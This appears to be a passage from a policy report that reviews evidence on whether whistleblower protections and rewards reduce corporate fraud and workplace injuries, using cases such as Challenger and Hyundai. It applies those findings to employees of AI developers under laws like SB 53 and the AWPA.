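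The sample consisted of 317 public companies whose employees had complained to OSHA of retaliation between 2003 and 2010, according to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*. It therefore omits whistleblowers who stayed anonymous or whose employers didn't retaliate. Employees are also most likely to complain when a company's conduct is unusually bad, so some of these companies might have improved anyway. The comparison group reduces that problem but doesn't remove it. Wilde also measured the effect of actual allegations, not of laws that protect the people who make them.

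Investors also punish companies accused of misconduct. Bowen, Call and Rajgopal found in *Whistle Blowing Target Firm Characteristics and Economic Consequences* that share prices fell by an average of 2.8% relative to the market in the five days around a public allegation of financial misconduct, and by 7.3% when the allegation involved manipulated earnings. For a developer worth $500 billion, a 2.8% fall is $14 billion, or 14,000 times SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million. But investors may react much less to a hazard that mainly threatens other people.

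### Job protection and workplace injuries

Safety regulators depend on employees even more than fraud investigators do. Employees trigger more than half of OSHA's inspections, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2025).

*Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) provides the best evidence that protecting whistleblowers prevents harm. It examines the public policy exception to at-will employment, which lets workers sue if they are fired in violation of clear public policy. Only California recognised the exception in 1970, but 42 states did by 1990. Courts adopted it when a suitable case happened to reach them, so the timing probably had little to do with local safety trends.

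The researchers counted OSHA inspections that followed a worker's death or the hospitalisation of at least three workers. After a state adopted the exception, its injury rate fell by 11% to 13% relative to other states. The fall began within a year and lasted at least five years. Injury rates had not been diverging before the exception was adopted. Employers also complied better with safety rules, which suggests that they removed hazards and did not merely hide injuries.

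Statutes passed by state legislatures had less effect than the common-law exception, which had allowed punitive damages from the start. In the simplest comparison, whistleblower statutes were associated with an 8% fall in injuries, but the result was sensitive to the method. Statutes worked better in states that imposed larger penalties on employers who broke them. This counts against laws that rely on small penalties, such as California's $10,000 for retaliation, and supports the doubled back pay in the AWPA.

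The exception protected injured workers who claimed compensation as well as workers who reported violations, and the study cannot fully separate the two. The employees were also the people at risk. An AI engineer usually warns about harm to strangers, so she may have less personal reason to speak up.

Newer research supports the same conclusion. In *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work*, Konstantinos Bozos and colleagues studied state laws that help people defeat lawsuits meant to silence them. They compared workplaces of the same company in different states, which rules out many differences between companies as explanations for the results. Injury rates fell where states adopted such laws, and fell further where the laws were stronger.

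### When losing a job costs less

The earlier model of the employee's choice predicts more reports when retaliation does employees less harm. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested this using large increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce the financial harm of dismissal without changing whistleblower law. Workers filed more safety complaints after benefits rose. Regulators also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints had merit. The effect was strongest at companies where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor staff relations.

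Dahl and Knepper (2022), in *The Value of Outside Options Amid the Threat of Retaliation*, examined sexual-harassment complaints after North Carolina halved its unemployment insurance. Complaints became over 30% more selective, meaning that a larger share had merit, probably because victims with weaker evidence no longer dared to complain.

Unemployment benefits would make little difference to an engineer who stands to lose $2 million, but the same principle should apply to rules that protect her equity.

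### What internal reports achieve

Evidence suggests that companies with many internal complaints tend to be well run. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 public companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer serious lawsuits.

The researchers also looked at how much information employees gave and how often managers followed up, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. In a 2018 version of the study, a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the internal reporting system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years.

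This is only a correlation. Good managers may both encourage complaints and avoid lawsuits, in which case installing a hotline at a badly run company would achieve little. Still, an AI developer shouldn't treat an unused hotline as proof that nothing is wrong.

### How the American reward programmes pay

The SEC pays people for tips that lead to successful enforcement. The False Claims Act goes further and lets a private person sue on the government's behalf. The lawsuit stays secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to join. A defendant that loses normally owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties.

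| | SEC programme | False Claims Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower's share | 10% to 30% of the money collected | 15% to 25% if the government joins the lawsuit; 25% to 30% if it does not |
| Minimum size of case | Sanctions above $1 million | None |
| Total paid to whistleblowers | More than $2.2 billion by September 2024 | More than $7 billion from 1987 to 2018 |

The SEC total comes from the agency's annual report for 2024. The False Claims Act total comes from *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021).

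Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* describes a case in which a former surgeon in Brazil reported that the local unit of the medical-device maker Zimmer Biomet was paying kickbacks. The SEC imposed a $30 million penalty in 2017 and paid the surgeon $4.5 million, or 15% of the penalty. The article also cites a Bloomberg investigation which found that the SEC often ignored its own rules and kept much of its whistleblower programme's work from the public.

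### Do rewards deter fraud?

Researchers cannot tell from the number of tips whether protections and rewards reduce concealment, because successful deterrence leaves less to report. Berger and Lee instead used the F-score, which estimates from a company's published accounts how likely it is that the company manipulated them.

The Dodd-Frank Act introduced the SEC's whistleblower reward programme for all public companies at almost the same time, so there was no obvious comparison group. But some states already rewarded people who reported fraud against the state, which could include fraud by a company in which the state's pension fund had invested. Dodd-Frank therefore changed much less for those companies than for the rest. Berger and Lee found that the estimated probability of fraud fell by 12% to 22% at companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards, relative to those already exposed.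 The earlier state laws had a similar effect, which was larger where rewards were more generous.

Another research team had estimated that about 11% of large public companies commit fraud at any given time. If so, a 17% reduction would prevent fraud at roughly 2% of these large companies.

The main weakness is that the F-score measures warning signs of fraud rather than fraud itself, so a company that learned to make its accounts look cleaner would also score better. Dodd-Frank protected whistleblowers as well as paying them, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from money alone. The study also does not measure the programme's costs.

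### What larger rewards do to whistleblowers and lawsuits

Dey and colleagues studied more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012. In that period, three appeals courts made decisions that increased what whistleblowers in their regions could expect to gain. Courts there then received 6.9% more lawsuits than courts elsewhere. The Justice Department investigated for 36.5% longer on average, and the share of lawsuits it joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3%.

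If larger rewards had mainly attracted weak claims, the Justice Department should have dropped more cases quickly. Overworked staff could explain the longer investigations, but would less easily explain the higher rates of joining and settling.

Businesses also object that rewards tempt employees to bypass internal channels. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) would limit the reward to 10% for anyone who sued without first reporting inside the company. But the researchers found no decline in the share of whistleblowers who had reported internally first. According to the lawsuits, companies opened an internal investigation in only 6% of cases and tried to cover up the problem in 10%. These figures come from the whistleblowers, who had reason to make their employers look bad, and leave out problems that companies fixed before anyone sued.

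The researchers also tracked up to 1,168 whistleblowers. Ten years later, their annual income was about $6,500 lower than that of similar colleagues, while the expected reward was about $140,000. This looks much less bleak than the earlier results on the 17 named employees, but the income figure relies on the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived, so someone who lost half their salary and stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing. The figure is also a poor guide to what AI workers risk, because they can lose far more in equity than most whistleblowers ever earned.

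### Rewards and public judgement

Some people worry that payment makes whistleblowing look mercenary and deters those who would have reported out of conscience. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) tested this in a laboratory experiment where participants could report a manager who broke the law at the public's expense. In some versions, other participants could express approval or disapproval of the decision to report.

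Rewards made people considerably more likely to report and did little to weaken the influence of social approval. The prospect of being judged encouraged reporting when the public could see the misconduct's harm, but discouraged it when the public knew less about the harm.

AI whistleblowers often report a danger that has not yet caused visible harm. The public can see why someone spoke up if a model has disabled a hospital's computers, but someone who reports that a model showed in a test that it could do so may look like a disloyal employee making a fuss about nothing. A reward could matter more to her than to someone who exposes a visible injury, though it would also make it easy for critics to attack her motives.

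### Does protection invite weak claims?

An employee who expects to be fired for poor work has a reason to report a hazard, because the report may make her harder to fire. Mechtenberg and colleagues designed their laboratory experiment around this problem. In it, an employer could misbehave, an employee could report it, and a prosecutor could investigate. Some employees were unproductive, and the employer gained by dismissing them.

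Protection increased reporting, but when a report alone was enough to qualify for it, unproductive employees also made unfounded claims and prosecutors became less responsive. Protection also failed to deter employers, who misbehaved about as much as they did without it. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) reached the same conclusion in the published version, *Whistleblower protection*, and added that the expected improvement in detection did not appear either.

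In another version of the experiment, employees received protection only if an investigation confirmed their report. Unfounded claims fell sharply, and employers misbehaved less than when any report earned protection. Applied to AI, however, this rule would leave people who made honest mistakes unprotected. The engineer who mistook a replica hospital server for a real one would lose her job, and others would wait until they were certain before reporting.

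The experiment supports the objection, but its rules made unfounded claims unusually attractive because anyone who reported could not be fired. Under SB 53 and the AWPA, an employee must have a reasonable basis for her report, and a company can still dismiss her if it proves it would have done so anyway. The prosecutors in the experiment also had only the report as evidence, whereas an AI engineer can often provide test logs.

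Field evidence is more reassuring, but it mostly concerns rewards. Dyck and colleagues found a smaller share of frivolous lawsuits in healthcare than in other industries, even though healthcare whistleblowers could win large sums under the False Claims Act. Someone with a false claim has little hope of a reward, because rewards depend on the government recovering money. But protection from dismissal benefits an employee as soon as they file a report, even if it is false. The Act's success therefore does not prove that protection alone will attract only good reports.

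OSHA dismissed 56% of the whistleblower cases it decided between 2006 and 2016, as Mechtenberg and colleagues note, but this doesn't show how many reports were false. The cases were complaints about retaliation, and many could have failed for lack of proof that a report led to the punishment, even if the report was true.

The experiment's most useful lesson for AI is that the effect of whistleblower protection depends partly on the official who receives the report. If protection doubles the number of warnings but the office has the same three technical experts, each warning may get less attention. Unless a regulator has enough skilled staff to separate good reports from bad ones, a stronger law may deter less concealment than lawmakers expect.

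### The Challenger warning

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* shows how a hazard report differs from a fraud report. Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. In July 1985 he wrote to a vice-president, warning that a failure of the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew.

On January 27, 1986, the evening before the launch, he and other engineers advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. They had evidence that cold made the rings less effective, but they could not prove at what temperature a joint would fail. NASA managers challenged their advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

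Someone who exposes fraud normally describes something that has already happened, so investigators can compare the company's claims with its records. Boisjoly was making a prediction, and his managers could point to 24 shuttle flights without the loss of a crew. If they had delayed the launch until a warm day and it had gone well, he might never have been able to show that he was right, because heeding a safety warning often prevents the accident that would have been the best evidence for it.

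Boisjoly later sued Thiokol under the False Claims Act, the country's most generous reward law, arguing that the company had falsely certified the boosters as safe. In *United States ex rel. Boisjoly v. Morton Thiokol* (1988), a federal court dismissed the claim, treating the company's statement as an engineering judgement, not a false claim. He could not use the law even though the government was the customer and he had put his warning in writing months before seven people died.

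An AI developer could make a similar argument about a statement that its model is safe enough to release. The argument would be much weaker if the developer had said that the model passed a test it failed. Laws that require companies to publish specific test results therefore make some hazard reports more like fraud reports, because an investigator can check them.

The case also shows a limit of protection. Fear of dismissal did not keep Boisjoly silent before the launch. He and his colleagues warned the people who could stop it, but those people decided to go ahead.

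Laws can at least compensate people who report hazards without first requiring the government to recover money. In 2017 OSHA ordered the railway company Amtrak to reinstate an employee who had raised safety concerns about a contractor that tested concrete for tunnels, and to pay him $892,551 (Orr & Reno, *Employers Beware*). But the remedy can take years. In October 2024 OSHA announced that a judge had ordered the railway CSX to reinstate two employees and pay $453,000 over safety concerns they had raised in 2017.

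### Should anyone pay AI whistleblowers?

The main argument for rewards is that a court may award a protected engineer her lost pay but cannot make other developers hire her. Powerful people also face little penalty for retaliating. FREE Policy Briefs argues for rewards partly because British regulators imposed only a mild fine on a chief executive who had tried to uncover a whistleblower's identity.

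Funding the rewards is difficult. In the chemical-plant example, the developer has broken no law, so the government collects no money and a whistleblower's 30% share would be zero.

The car industry offers a partial solution. In 2015 Congress created rewards for people in the industry who report serious safety violations. They can receive 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties if those exceed $1 million. Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer, told the US road-safety regulator in 2016 that the company was not dealing properly with an engine defect. Hyundai and its affiliate Kia later agreed to pay penalties, and in 2021 the regulator awarded him more than $24 million. The regulator could seek those penalties because American law requires carmakers to report safety defects and recall cars in time.

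An AI reward programme could work the same way if Congress passed disclosure duties with substantial fines. Under the draft Great American AI Act, a developer could be fined up to $50 million for 50 days of concealment. A whistleblower who received 10% to 30% of that would get $5 million to $15 million, well above the $700,000 expected reward the unprotected engineer needs. The draft does not offer such rewards, and a reward programme still wouldn't help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

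Congress could pay for those reports through a levy. If five large developers each contributed $2 million a year, a fund could make ten awards of $1 million each year. The unprotected engineer would then report if she thought she had more than a 70% chance of receiving one. The agency would have to decide which warnings deserved an award without a court judgment or a sum of stolen money to base this on. It could require reproducible test results. It could also pay whether or not the hazard later caused harm, so that an employee would not earn more if a disaster followed.

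Some evidence supports the earlier worry that rewards encourage delay. In an experiment by Scheetz and Wall, people who knew about Dodd-Frank's rewards seemed more inclined to delay reporting. Some were confused about whether the reward depended on the size of the fraud or of the sanctions. A fixed award, reduced for each month of unexplained delay, would give AI workers an incentive to report sooner.

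A more serious objection is that the prospect of $5 million might persuade an employee to copy model weights or instructions for an attack to strengthen her claim. An agency could reduce this security risk by refusing to pay anyone who took more than the report required, but that would not recover a leaked file. It also seems odd to pay a safety tester a bonus for reporting a hazard that her employer already pays her to find.

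The evidence on fraud supports percentage rewards fairly well when a developer illegally conceals a hazard, but it supports prizes much less when the hazard is lawful and uncertain. In the second case, a fund that replaced lost pay and equity and covered legal fees seems a better first step, because it would remove much of the cost of an honest report without making an invented one profitable.

### Evidence from AI companies

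No published study has measured whether whistleblower protection makes AI companies conceal less. The closest evidence is an opinion survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), which asked 76 experts about 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Between 66% and 75% agreed that whistleblower protections would be effective, depending on the type of risk. Support for reporting safety incidents and sharing security information ranged from 70% to 91%.

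The survey's results rest on the generous assumptions that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would supervise it. Only about 8% of the experts worked in industry, so the results are also weak evidence of what people inside the companies would do.

OpenAI backed down over its exit agreements in 2024 after they were exposed, which shows that exposure can change an AI company's conduct. But this is one case, it involved contracts rather than a concealed hazard, and the pressure came mainly from the press.

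Better evidence will be hard to obtain, because there are few large developers and serious incidents are rare. Suppose developers report ten critical safety incidents a year and a new law reduces real incidents by 12%, as the public policy exception did for injuries. The expected number falls to 8.8, but chance alone would commonly move the total up or down by three. The law might also make companies report incidents they would once have hidden, so the official total could rise while AI became safer.

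Counts of whistleblower reports, such as California's annual totals, are similarly ambiguous. Mechtenberg and colleagues point out that an unchanged number could mean that protection failed, or that more people were willing to report but companies committed less misconduct.

Researchers could learn more by comparing offices of the same developer in different states, as Bozos and colleagues did with workplace injuries. If a developer shared anonymised records, researchers could see whether staff in New York, where the law protects more of them, raise concerns earlier than staff in California, and whether managers there fix more of the problems. They would have to account for differences between the jobs in each office. The companies with the most to hide would also be least likely to take part.
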